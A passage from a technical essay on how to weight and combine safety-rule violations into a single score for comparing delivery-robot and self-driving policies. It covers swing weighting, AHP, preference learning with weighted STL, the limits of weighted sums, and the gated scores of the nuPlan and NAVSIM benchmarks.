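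Moving the speed anchor from 2.5 to 2.0 m/s, which doubles the speed shortfalls, also halves the swing for Rule 2. If harm grows in a straight line with the excess speed, the swing is worth half as much and should get 25 points. Policy B's penalty in points then stays the same:

50 × 0.12 = 25 × 0.24 = 6

If experts kept the 50 points, they would double the penalty for speeding even though their view of it had not changed. After the change, the points are 100, 25 and 17, and the weights are about 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12. The weights of Rules 1 and 3 rise only because the total is smaller, and their ratio to each other is unchanged.

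Swing weighting needs only one judgement per rule, but the judgements are difficult. Danielson's *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* notes that decision-makers often struggle to state exact trade-offs, especially with many criteria. It surveys ways to generate plausible weights from less information, such as a ranking. One common formula, the rank-order centroid, averages all the sets of weights that agree with the ranking. For three rules it always gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. These happen to be close to the example's weights, but they would be the same if the experts thought a touch was a hundred times as bad as a fast corner. Harms covered by safety rules can differ by such factors, so a ranking alone is weak evidence for the weights.

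### Pairwise comparison

In another family of methods, experts compare two items at a time. The best known is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. For each pair, the expert picks the more important item and rates the difference on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose an expert rates a touch as 2 times as bad as severe speeding, severe speeding as 3 times as bad as severe turning, and a touch as 6 times as bad as severe turning. These answers are consistent, since 2 × 3 = 6. The weights are therefore in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, which again gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

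If the expert instead rates the touch as only 2 times as bad as severe turning, no weights can reproduce all three answers. AHP then computes a compromise. With three items, each weight is proportional to the cube root of the product of that item's three ratios, counting 1 for the comparison with itself:

- touch: ∛(1 × 2 × 2) = 1.59
- speeding: ∛(1/2 × 1 × 3) = 1.14
- turning: ∛(1/2 × 1/3 × 1) = 0.55

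Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17.

AHP also measures how inconsistent the expert's answers are. It uses λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios, which equals the number of items n if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. Here λ is 3.14, and the consistency index, (λ − n)/(n − 1), is 0.068. Saaty divided this index by the average index of tables filled with random answers, about 0.58 for three items, and recommended a result of at most 0.10. The expert's result is 0.12, so the Regulator should ask the expert again.

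The check catches slips and answers given without much thought. It can't show that the weights are right, because an expert who ignores the ranges can still give consistent answers. AHP's usual questions about importance make ignoring the ranges more likely. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* compared several methods and found that weights from AHP and from direct ratios responded significantly less to changes in range than swing weights and trade-off weights did. It also cast doubt on a proposed remedy, a bottom-up order of evaluation. A regulator who prefers pairwise questions should at least ask about specific events, such as a touch and a corner at 2.0 rad/s, rather than about "distance" and "turning".

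The nine-point scale is also too narrow for safety. An expert who thinks a collision is 50 times as bad as taking a corner fast can't say so when comparing the two directly. Even if a collision is only 5 times as bad as speeding, and speeding is 5 times as bad as taking a corner fast, the consistent rating for a collision against a fast corner is 25, which is still off the scale. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of rules, so that eight rules require 28.

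Critics also object that adding an option can reverse the ranking of two existing ones, as Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983. This happens when analysts also use AHP to score the options relative to each other. Using AHP only for the weights and fixed anchors for the measurements avoids the problem.

*Multi-criteria analysis* describes an alternative, MACBETH, in which the expert answers in words instead of ratios. The expert puts each difference into one of six categories, from "very weak" to "extreme", and a set of programs looks for scores from 0 to 100 that fit all the answers. If no such scores exist, the programs guide the expert through the changes that would make the answers compatible.

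### Testing weights by what they imply

Whatever method produced the weights, the Regulator can turn them back into statements about events and ask the experts whether they believe them. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one run in which the robot touches a person costs as much as

- 6 runs with a turn at 2.0 rad/s
- 15 runs with a turn at 1.4 rad/s, like the ones in B's recordings
- 2 runs at 2.5 m/s
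- 5 runs at 1.9 m/s, as in B's recordings
- 2 runs that pass a person at 0.25 m.

An expert may readily give severe turning 17 points, yet refuse to let the robot touch a person to avoid six fast corners. That refusal shows that the points were wrong. If the expert would refuse no matter how many corners were avoided, no choice of weights can fix the problem, because it comes from adding up the penalties for different rules.

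In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), W. Bradley Knox and co-authors applied tests of this kind to published research. They collected 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and examined the reward functions of ten in detail, mostly with help from the researchers who had written them. Nine of the ten gave enough information for the tests. These reward functions typically combine terms such as progress, collisions and comfort, so their weights raise the same questions as those of a safety score.

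The simpler test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the car that crashes a higher total.

The other test finds the crash risk at which a reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If G is the total reward for a trip and p the probability of arriving safely, this is the p for which

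G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose the reward is 0 for a parked car, 1 for a safe arrival and −9 for a crash. Then p is 0.9, so driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. A designer who would accept at most one crash in 100,000 trips needs a crash penalty of 99,999. Few people would choose a penalty that large just by judging how important collisions are.

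Knox and co-authors converted each p into kilometres per collision and compared the results with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, since it is the crash rate of that age group multiplied by 37, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, to which road standards don't apply.

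Low crash penalties can help during training, because a policy that is still learning crashes often and a heavy penalty can teach it to stay parked. Knox and co-authors answer that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to the true value as the driving improves. This reason for a low penalty doesn't apply to a regulator who only evaluates finished policies.

### Learning weights from choices between runs

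People who find it hard to put numbers on trade-offs can often say which of two runs they prefer, and a program can look for weights that reproduce their choices. Much of this work uses weighted STL, which attaches a positive weight to each part of an STL formula, and also to each moment in a time interval if some moments matter more. *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced this logic.

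For two conditions joined by "and", weighted STL uses the weights to adjust each margin, then takes the smaller result. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues, a signal has to stay at or above 1 (weight 4) and at or below 3 (weight 2) during certain periods. Each negative margin is multiplied by its condition's share of the total weight, 4/6 or 2/6. A signal that breaks only the lower limit, by 0.5, therefore scores worse (4/6 × −0.5 = −0.33) than one that breaks only the upper limit, by 0.75 (2/6 × −0.75 = −0.25).

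The paper also defines a version that uses averages instead of the minimum. In this version, a run that breaks any part gets the weighted sum of its negative margins. This is the same kind of sum as the shortfall score, but for a single run and without severe anchors. In both versions the user supplies the weights, and the paper leaves learning them to future work.

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) took up that problem in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated 100 runs of a car approaching a stop sign and 100 of a car approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. All the runs obeyed the traffic rule. They made 50 pairs of runs per scenario and asked eight people which run in each pair they preferred. They then used a program to try 1,000 random sets of weights on 35 of the pairs, to find weights that gave the preferred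 runs the higher weighted robustness. They used the remaining 15 pairs as a test.

The learned weights predicted 77.0% of the test choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing, averaged over participants and over ten random divisions of the pairs. Two standard methods for learning preferences were tested on the same choices. A Bradley–Terry model predicted 75.7% at the stop sign and 88.4% at the crossing, and a support vector machine predicted 76.7% and 88.7%. On ordinary choices, weighted STL did about as well as the standard methods or slightly better.

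Karagulle and colleagues showed the difference using one participant's data and 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run obeyed the stop sign and the other did not. Weighted STL ranked the lawful run higher in every pair, the Bradley–Terry model in 40% of pairs and the support vector machine in 31%. Adding 50 more such pairs to the training data raised the two standard methods to 87% and 100%, but neither is guaranteed to rank new pairs correctly.

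Weighted STL guarantees that a run that breaks the formula has negative robustness whatever the weights, because multiplying a number by a positive weight does not change its sign. If the formula requires a full stop and a participant prefers a rolling one, the program that fits the weights fails to reproduce that choice.

A sum of shortfalls keeps part of this protection. A policy with no violations scores 0, and any violation makes the penalty positive, so a fully compliant policy always ranks ahead of a violating one, whatever positive weights are used. A sum of raw robustness values lacks this property, because a wide margin on one rule can outweigh a violation of another. When both policies have violations, as A and B do, the order depends on the weights under either sum.

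The experiment also leaves out the judgement that a safety score needs most, which is how many fast corners are as bad as a touch. The participants compared only lawful runs, so their choices reflect taste in driving style. To make the missing judgement, experts would have to compare runs that break different rules. They would also need patience, since Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 pairs could be overwhelming. In the stop-sign scenario, the researchers asked participants the same questions twice, and all the methods predicted poorly for people whose answers changed.

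In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) replaced the random search with an exact one. They made the search easier by taking logarithms, which turn the products of weights in nested formulas into sums. Because negative numbers have no logarithm, the method first removes the parts of each calculation that can't affect its result, which leaves values that all have the same sign. A standard solver can then look for the weights that agree with the most choices. In a simulation, a robot had to visit one of two regions and then a third while avoiding an unsafe area. The weights were learned from only five pairs of runs, and reversing the choice in one pair changed the robot's route.

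Their larger test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula had five parts: laps completed, starting position, gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The program learned weights from the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024 and then predicted the order in 2025. The percentages are the share of pairs of cars in the right order:

| | Training races | 2025 race |
|---|---|---|
| Only cars that finished: random search | 86.7% | 82.5% |
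| Only cars that finished: solver | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| All cars: random search | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| All cars: solver | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| All cars, formula without lap times: solver | 90.2% | 64.7% |

The solver always fitted the training races better, but for cars that finished, the better fit did not improve predictions for the new race. Removing the lap-time part made the fit even closer but the predictions much worse. Weights that reproduce past judgements very well may be fitted to quirks of those particular judgements, so a regulator should keep some judgements aside for testing.

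Among the cars that finished, laps completed had the lowest weight of the five parts. With all cars included, its weight was the second highest. This is probably a range effect. Nearly all finishers complete nearly all the laps, so the lap count is of little use for ranking cars unless the data include those that dropped out. Learned weights therefore depend on the runs in the sample, just as stated weights depend on the anchors.

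Weights in weighted STL can be learned from a policy's own runs rather than from anyone's preferences. *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2025) does this to explain the policy's behaviour. Such weights can help a Designer understand a policy, but using them to score it would be circular.

### When experts disagree

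Suppose a second expert also gives the touch 100 points but gives severe speeding only 10 instead of 50. The first expert then treats a touch as being as bad as 2 severe speeding runs, and the second treats it as being as bad as 10. Averaging their points for speeding gives 30, which makes a touch as bad as 3.3 speeding runs. Averaging the two ratios, 2 and 10, gives 6 instead. The geometric mean gives √(2 × 10), or about 4.5, whether it is applied to the points or to the ratios. Because the choice of average can nearly double the result, the Regulator should make it before seeing how any policy scores.

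It is better to find out why the experts disagree before averaging their weights. One may believe that a robot at 2.5 m/s often injures people, and the other that it can nearly always stop in time. Braking tests could settle this factual disagreement. If the experts agree on the facts but still choose different weights, an average hides the disagreement, and the Regulator learns more from computing the score once with each expert's weights.

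*Multi-criteria analysis* warns that the people who know most about a subject may have a stake in the outcome, and recommends choosing experts who don't. In ROVER, this is a reason for the Regulator to recruit the experts without the Designer's involvement.

The manual also describes a dispute over nuclear waste in the United States. Analysts had ranked five possible disposal sites by a weighted method. The Department of Energy then chose the sites ranked first, third and fifth for further study, and 46 lawsuits followed. A congressional investigation supported the analysis but found the department's decision process flawed. Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt later recommended including the objectives of the main interest groups, stating every value judgement openly and having independent experts review the work. A safety score for a delivery robot needs a less formal process, but anyone affected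 by it should be able to see the points and the reasons for them.

### Equal weights

Because of these difficulties, a regulator might prefer to weight every rule equally. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He found that when predicting outcomes such as students' performance, a simple sum of standardised measurements often did better than expert judgement and nearly as well as weights fitted to data. Experts were useful mainly for knowing which measurements to include and whether higher or lower values were better.

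Equal weights work well in such tasks partly because the measurements tend to rise and fall together. A student with good grades usually has good test scores too, so most sets of weights produce similar rankings. Safety rules can rank policies in opposite orders, as they do for A and B, and then the weights matter more. Dawes could also check his predictions against what happened to the students, but a safety score is a judgement about harms, so there is no such outcome to check it against.

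Equal weights are not neutral either. *Multi-criteria analysis* calls it a misuse to add up performance across criteria without establishing that the criteria contribute equally. In the example, equal weights treat touching a person as being as bad as taking one corner at 2.0 rad/s.

Evidence from language-model agents gives some support to simple weights, though not to equal ones. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to use tools such as web search safely. The reward was a weighted average of four scores: choice of tools, inputs to the tools, safety of the final response, and helpfulness. Compared with weights that a language model generated for each task, a fixed set improved safety scores by 0.1 to 3.0 percentage points and changed scores for useful tool use by between −1.0 and +0.8 points.

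Leaving a score out had larger effects. Removing the response safety score lowered the safety result by 12.0 points, and removing the tool choice score lowered it by 5.7. The comparison tested what models learn from a reward, not how a score ranks finished policies, and Loye and colleagues had selected their fixed weights by experiment. Still, it fits Dawes's finding that the choice of measurements often matters more than fine adjustments to their weights. If experts have limited time, a regulator should probably use it first to check whether the list of rules is complete, then to correct exchange rates that are wrong by a factor of ten, and only then to decide whether speeding deserves 50 points or 45.

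## What adding the numbers up assumes

The experts' weights (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) and the mean normalised shortfalls are all the Regulator needs to score the two invented policies. Subtracting each weighted sum from 1 makes the higher score the better one:

- Policy A: 1 − (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.04) = 1 − 0.022 = 0.978
- Policy B: 1 − (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.20) = 1 − 0.062 = 0.938

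A policy that never breaks a rule scores 1, and a policy that reaches every severe anchor in every run scores 0. Policy A scores 0.04 higher than policy B.

Experts who watched all 200 recordings might rank the policies differently from a weighted sum of measurements. Sakano and colleagues use such a sum without stating when it would match the experts' ranking. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions, which can easily fail for a delivery robot.

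### Judging each rule separately

In a weighted sum, a violation carries the same penalty whatever else happens in the run. The penalty for driving at 2.5 m/s is 0.3 whether the robot is in an empty corridor or next to a child.

Adding up the scores assumes that the experts' preferences satisfy preferential independence. This means that if two runs do equally well on some of the rules, how well they both do on those rules doesn't affect which run the experts prefer. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if this is true for every group of rules, and some technical conditions such as continuity hold, a sum can represent the experts' preferences. His result needs at least three rules, and the two-rule case requires a further condition. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book made preferential independence something analysts check in practice.

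The assumption behind adding the numbers up fails when the robot speeds beside a person. Suppose that nobody is nearby, and the robot drives at 1.8 m/s in Run X and turns at 2.0 rad/s in Run Y. X's penalty is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and Y's is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so X is slightly better. The experts might agree, since a sharp turn can tip over the parcels.

Now suppose both robots also pass a person at 0.25 m. This adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to both costs, which become 0.39 and 0.40, so X still scores better. But the experts may now prefer Y. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot at 1.8 m/s needs 44% more room to stop than one at 1.5 m/s. No weights can reproduce both preferences, because adding the same amount to two costs never changes their order.

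The best remedy is usually to write the combination as a rule of its own. With p for the distance to the nearest person, such a rule could be

G[0,T] (if p < 1 then v ≤ 0.8)

which limits the speed to 0.8 m/s whenever a person is less than 1 m away. The "Wait to Accelerate" rule in ROVER has this form. Once the car turns sharply, it must not accelerate until the turn has levelled out. Separate limits on turning and acceleration would miss that combination.

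The robustness of a rule that combines speed and distance mixes metres with metres per second, so it is simpler to measure the shortfall as the largest excess speed while a person is within 1 m. A fast, close pass can break the combined rule and both original rules at once, so the combined rule's weight should cover only the extra harm that the combination causes.

### Violations in the same run

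A policy produces many different runs, and the score uses only each rule's average over them, so it doesn't depend on which violations happened in the same run. This is harmless only if the experts don't care about those combinations, a condition called additive independence, which Peter Fishburn analysed in the 1960s.

Two more invented policies show the difference:

| | Policy D | Policy E |
|---|---|---|
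| Runs that only pass a person at 0.25 m | 10 | 0 |
| Runs that only reach 2.5 m/s | 10 | 0 |
| Runs that do both | 0 | 10 |
| Runs without a violation | 80 | 90 |
| Mean shortfall, distance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean shortfall, speed | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score | 0.94 | 0.94 |

An expert who worries about fast robots near people will consider E worse. Another expert may prefer E because 90 of its deliveries were faultless, compared with 80 of D's. Both experts reject additive independence, though they disagree about which policy is safer. The problem doesn't affect A and B, because none of their runs breaks more than one rule.

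In The Regulator, Sakano and colleagues compute a table of robustness values before averaging, with one row per run and one column per specification. The table shows which violations occurred in the same run, but TRV, LRV and AVRV lose that information because each summarizes a single column. Counting the runs with two or more violations takes little effort and shows whether the loss matters for the policies being compared.

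But even a row doesn't show whether a robot broke both rules at the same moment. The robot could have crept past a person and later sped down an empty corridor. A combined rule like the one above can tell this run apart from one where the robot sped past a person, because it checks each moment.

If the experts really are indifferent between policies like D and E, there is a strong argument for a sum. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining several people's preferences into a group preference. The theorem assumes that each person has a utility function that describes their preferences, that the group has one too, and that if two gambles have the same expected utility for every person, they have the same expected utility for the group. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the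 individual utilities.

The argument also applies to a safety score, with rules in place of people. If a Regulator judges policies by their expected result and holds that two policies with the same mean shortfall on every rule are always equally safe, the Regulator has to use a weighted sum. The comparison of D and E is a quick way to find out whether the experts accept this.

### A constant exchange rate

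Debreu's conditions allow a sum of curves, in which the penalty for breaking each rule can rise slowly at first and steeply later. ROVER's formula uses straight lines, so the trade-off between two rules is the same at every level of violation.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a case where a constant rate is right. A mining company chooses among policies that produce different amounts of several minerals, and it sells each mineral at a market price per kilo. The thousandth kilo of a mineral brings in as much as the first, so the weighted sum, with the prices as weights, is the company's income.

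Harm to people has no set price, and the rate at which it counts against other things can vary. One way it can vary is with the depth of a violation within a run, since a touch may be much worse than two close passes. Squaring the shortfalls before averaging them, or applying another curve, accounts for this by giving deeper violations more weight.

Adding the numbers up also assumes that each additional violation of the same kind is equally bad. This assumption is easier to defend than the previous one, because if each touch hurts one person, ten touches do ten times as much harm as one. It fails when the consequences accumulate. For example, a hospital might accept one touch a month but ban the robots after the third. To check the assumption, the Regulator can ask the experts how many speeding runs are as bad as one more touch, first for a policy that touches people in 1% of runs and then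 for one that does so in 20%. If the answers differ a lot, a single weight can't represent both.

The assumption also matters less when the policies are similar. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so a constant rate is safer for comparing a policy with last month's version than for comparing two unrelated robots.

### Making up for violations

A weighted sum lets good behaviour on one rule offset violations of another without limit. Policy F, a hypothetical retrained version of B, never speeds or turns too fast. It touches a person in 3 of its 100 runs and keeps its distance in the other 97. It scores 1 − 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.982, higher than A's 0.978, even though A never touched anyone.

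Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, report the same criticism of composite indicators, such as national development indices and university rankings, most of which are weighted averages. Partly for this reason, the United Nations changed the formula of its Human Development Index in 2010 from a weighted average of scores for health, education and income to the cube root of their product. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has an average of 0.5, the same as a country with 0.5 on all three. Under the new formula, the first country gets 0.36 and the second still gets 0.5.

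The same change would do little for a safety score. If we raise each rule's value (1 minus the mean shortfall) to the power of its weight and multiply the results, A gets 0.978, B gets 0.935 and F gets 0.982. These scores are almost the same as before, because a product of numbers close to 1 behaves much like a sum. A severe but rare violation leaves its rule's value close to 1, so it barely lowers the product.

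Offsetting is reasonable when the rules protect against the same kind of harm. A speed limit exists largely because fast robots injure people, and 100 runs may be too few to contain an injury. An expert who refuses to accept a light touch, however much it would reduce speeding, may choose the more dangerous robot.

The case for adding scores is weaker when the rules protect different things. Sakano and colleagues limit sharp turns to reduce wear on the robot's wheels, and they give wear and collisions as an example of unequal importance. Someone might reasonably say that no reduction in wheel wear justifies hitting a person. A regulator who agrees needs a rule that prevents less wear from offsetting a collision, such as a gate or a priority order.

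### A balanced policy that no weights select

So far the problem has been that given weights can produce the wrong ranking. In some cases every possible set of weights does. Take three invented policies and two rules:

| | Mean shortfall, Rule 1 | Mean shortfall, Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0 | 1 |
| Policy Q | 1 | 0 |
| Policy R | 0.6 | 0.6 |

P and Q each keep one rule perfectly and break the other as badly as possible in every run. R does moderately badly on both. An expert who considers a complete failure on either rule unacceptable will prefer R. The table doesn't make that preference irrational, since neither P nor Q is better than R on both rules.

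Let the weight of Rule 1 be w and the weight of Rule 2 be 1 − w. The weighted sums are

- P: w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − w
- Q: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w
- R: w × 0.6 + (1 − w) × 0.6 = 0.6

Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or less. So P or Q has a lower penalty than R, whatever the weights.

On a graph with one shortfall on each axis, the straight line between P and Q separates R from the origin. Points with the same weighted sum also form a straight line, and the weights set its slope. As this second line moves outward from the origin, it reaches P or Q before R whatever the weights, so R never has the lowest sum. If R had shortfalls of 0.4 on both rules, it would lie on the origin's side of the line between P and Q, and equal weights would select it.

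A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every rule and better on one. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains that if the Pareto-optimal results form a curve that bends towards the origin everywhere, varying the weights can reach every part of it. Weighted sums skip any part that bends away from the origin, as the curve does at R.

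They also explain why evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced results, even on a curve without such a part. The ratio of the weights corresponds to the slope of the curve at the selected point. If a long stretch of the curve has nearly the same slope throughout, a small change in the weights moves the choice from one end of the stretch to the other. So a Regulator who tries weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on may see only a few distinct trade-offs.

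Researchers have met the same limit in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from several rewards at once. Combining the rewards into one number is called scalarisation, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as by far the most popular method. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) use three test problems with known Pareto-optimal solutions to argue against relying on scalarisation. They recommend that a system produce a set of policies that approximates all the Pareto-optimal trade-offs.

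Other ways of combining the rewards can find the solutions that a weighted sum skips, but they don't always work better. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared a weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal result. With equal weights, Chebyshev scalarisation would select R, whose largest weighted shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for P and Q. In the paper's experiments, it found solutions that the weighted sum could not, and it did better than the sum in the first experiment but worse in the second.

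#### Mixing policies

The limit no longer applies if the Regulator may mix policies. Tossing a coin before each run to choose between P and Q gives an average shortfall of 0.5 on each rule, lower than R's 0.6. Buying half the robots from each supplier has the same effect.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) builds on the general version of this fact. In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the average returns of all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, form a shape without dents. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to defend weighted sums, because every Pareto-optimal result is then the best for some weights. However, it may only be tied for best. With equal weights, P, Q and every mixture of them have a penalty of 0.5, so the sum does not favor the balanced mixture.

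A mixture may also be unacceptable. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of medical treatment, where deciding by coin toss may be inappropriate. For the delivery robots, suppose Rule 1 is the distance from people. R comes within 0.2 m of someone in every run, while the mixture touches someone in half of its runs. The mixture has the better average, but many experts would prefer R. They would be objecting to the straight-line scale and to averaging. With a steeper curve for distance, R's shortfall could fall well below 0.5.

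#### What one reward can express

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single reward that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate prove a related result for a Designer who has several such rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their average totals. If any single reward of this kind can reproduce the whole ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Except in trivial cases, no single reward of this kind can reproduce a worst-case ranking or a priority order.

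They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. It is much easier to find a reward that makes one chosen policy the best, and they show that this is always possible if the policy always acts the same way in the same state. They use the stricter test because training a robot rarely produces the best possible policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones that training might produce.

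The theorem gives one reason to prefer the weighted sum, which is the only form that a Designer can use with a standard training method without distorting the ranking. But the theorem doesn't apply directly to ROVER's measurements, because it concerns rewards that add up over time, while the robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest margin in a run.

### Stated weight and actual influence

With a weight of 0.6, the distance rule appears to decide most of the score. It has the least influence of the three rules on the gap between A and B:

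| Rule | Weight | B's mean shortfall minus A's | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people | 0.6 | −0.01 | −0.006 |
| Speed | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Turning | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Total | | | 0.040 |

Turning has one-sixth the weight of distance but more than twice the effect, because A and B differ much more on turning. A rule's influence on a ranking depends on its weight and on how widely the policies' results vary.

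Paruolo and colleagues measure influence as the share by which the variance of the final score would fall, on average, if one variable were held fixed. They illustrate it with a university dean who gives equal weights to publications, teaching and administration. If publications vary seven times as much as the other two (in variance) and the three are unrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance of the score and the others for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the others, but its own formula gives 11%.)

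Scaling all three to the same variance does not fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has almost three times the influence of publications, because a person who does well on one tends to do well on the other. The same can happen with safety rules. A policy that always rushes tends to break the rules on speed, turning and braking together, so a list with many such rules gives rushing more influence than any single weight suggests.

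Paruolo and colleagues found large differences in published indices:

- In the 2009 Human Development Index, income had three times the weight of school enrolment (33% against 11%), but the two had nearly the same influence. Countries that do well on one of the index's four measures usually do well on the others, so the weights hardly matter.
- In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence.
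- In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight. Fixing one would have reduced the variance of the index by about two thirds, and fixing the other by less than a tenth. Some components of this index rise as others fall, so they partly cancel.

They also asked whether other weights could have produced the intended influence. For four of the five indices they tested, the only solution included negative weights, which in a safety score would reward violations.

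For a Regulator, though, unequal influence is not in itself a fault. If every candidate keeps its distance from people in every run, the distance rule doesn't affect the ranking, and it shouldn't. Adjusting the weights until each rule had its intended influence would make them depend on which policies were being compared, and they would no longer reflect how bad each violation is. It is a mistake, however, to tell readers that distance "counts for 60% of the score", and a table of contributions like the one above avoids it.

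### When a sum is the right form

A weighted sum is correct if the score measures expected harm and the harms add up. Suppose the experts could estimate the average harm from each kind of violation in one unit, such as days of injury. If that harm is proportional to the normalised shortfall and doesn't depend on what else happens in the run, the total expected harm per run is the weighted sum of the mean shortfalls. Anyone who objects to the result then has to name a specific fault, such as an estimate that is too low, a harm that grows faster than the shortfall, or a combination of violations that needs its own rule.

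A sum also uses all the runs, unlike a worst-case value. If all the weights are positive, improving on any rule without getting worse on any other raises the score.

The calculation is also easy to check. A supplier who disputes B's score of 0.938 can see that 0.036 of the 0.062 penalty comes from speeding, look up the 30 runs that caused it, and argue about the limit, the anchor or the weight.

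## Minimum requirements, worst-case scores and priority orders

Policy F has the highest weighted score of the invented delivery robot policies, although it touches a person in 3 of its 100 runs. A much larger weight on the distance rule would put A ahead. But if F had touched a person in only one run, A would be worse than F on all three mean shortfalls, so no positive weights could put A ahead. A regulator who won't accept any touch has to combine the measurements differently.

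### Gates inside a driving score

A gate is a minimum requirement that a policy must pass whatever its other results. Two benchmarks for self-driving cars build gates into their scores by multiplication. One of them is nuPlan, from the company Motional. It runs a planner, the program that decides where and how fast the car drives, through simulated traffic scenarios based on recordings of expert drivers. The score for each scenario is a weighted average multiplied by four gates:

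| Term | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | gate | 0 after hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or several objects; 0.5 after hitting one object, such as a cone; otherwise 1 |
| Staying on the road | gate | 0 if a corner of the car is more than 0.3 m outside the drivable area; otherwise 1 |
| Driving against traffic | gate | 0 for more than 6 m within a second; 0.5 for more than 2 m; otherwise 1 |
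| Making progress | gate | 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the expert's distance; otherwise 1 |
| Time to collision | weight 5 | 1 if it stays above 0.95 s; otherwise 0 |
| Distance covered | weight 5 | share of the expert's distance, up to 1 |
| Speed limit | weight 4 | falls from 1 towards 0 as speeding gets worse or lasts longer |
| Comfort | weight 2 | 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk stay within limits; otherwise 0 |

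(One table in the documentation prints a weight of 5 for driving against traffic, but the text treats it as a multiplier.)

Suppose a car covers 80% of the expert's distance, keeps to the speed limit and drives smoothly, but comes so close to something that it fails on time to collision. Its weighted average is

(5 × 0 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 0.625

If the car touches nothing, it keeps the 0.625. If it knocks over one cone, it gets 0.31, and if it hits a pedestrian, it gets 0. In a plain weighted average with a fifth term of weight 5 for collisions, the car that hit the pedestrian would still get 10/21, or 0.48.

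The progress gate prevents a parked car from beating the car that drove. A parked car can earn full marks for time to collision, speed and comfort, which gives an average of 11/16, or 0.69, and without the gate that would be the higher score.

NAVSIM, the other benchmark, scores short planned paths on recorded scenes. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the terms of its version 2, which combine as

NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

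The four gates cover at-fault collisions (NC), the drivable area (DAC), driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). The average combines progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC). Version 1 had only the first two gates, and its average used progress, time to collision and comfort with weights of 5, 5 and 2. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that the measures are split this way because a single failed gate brings the score to zero, while the terms in the average allow compromises, for example between comfort and progress.

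Anyone comparing published NAVSIM scores should check the formula first. *WAM Flow* (2026) prints the version 2 formula with weights of 5 each for lane keeping and extended comfort, a weight of 2 for one other comfort term, and a divisor of 22. A planner that fails only on lane keeping scores 0.88 with the weights in *SafeDrive* and 0.77 with those in *WAM Flow*. The difference may only be a mistake in the printed formula.

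### Gates and averages

These gates apply to each run separately. Motional then averages the scores over all scenarios, so good runs can again make up for collisions. A planner that hits a pedestrian in one scenario out of 100 and drives perfectly in the rest scores 0.99, which ranks it above a planner that never hits anyone but averages 0.95.

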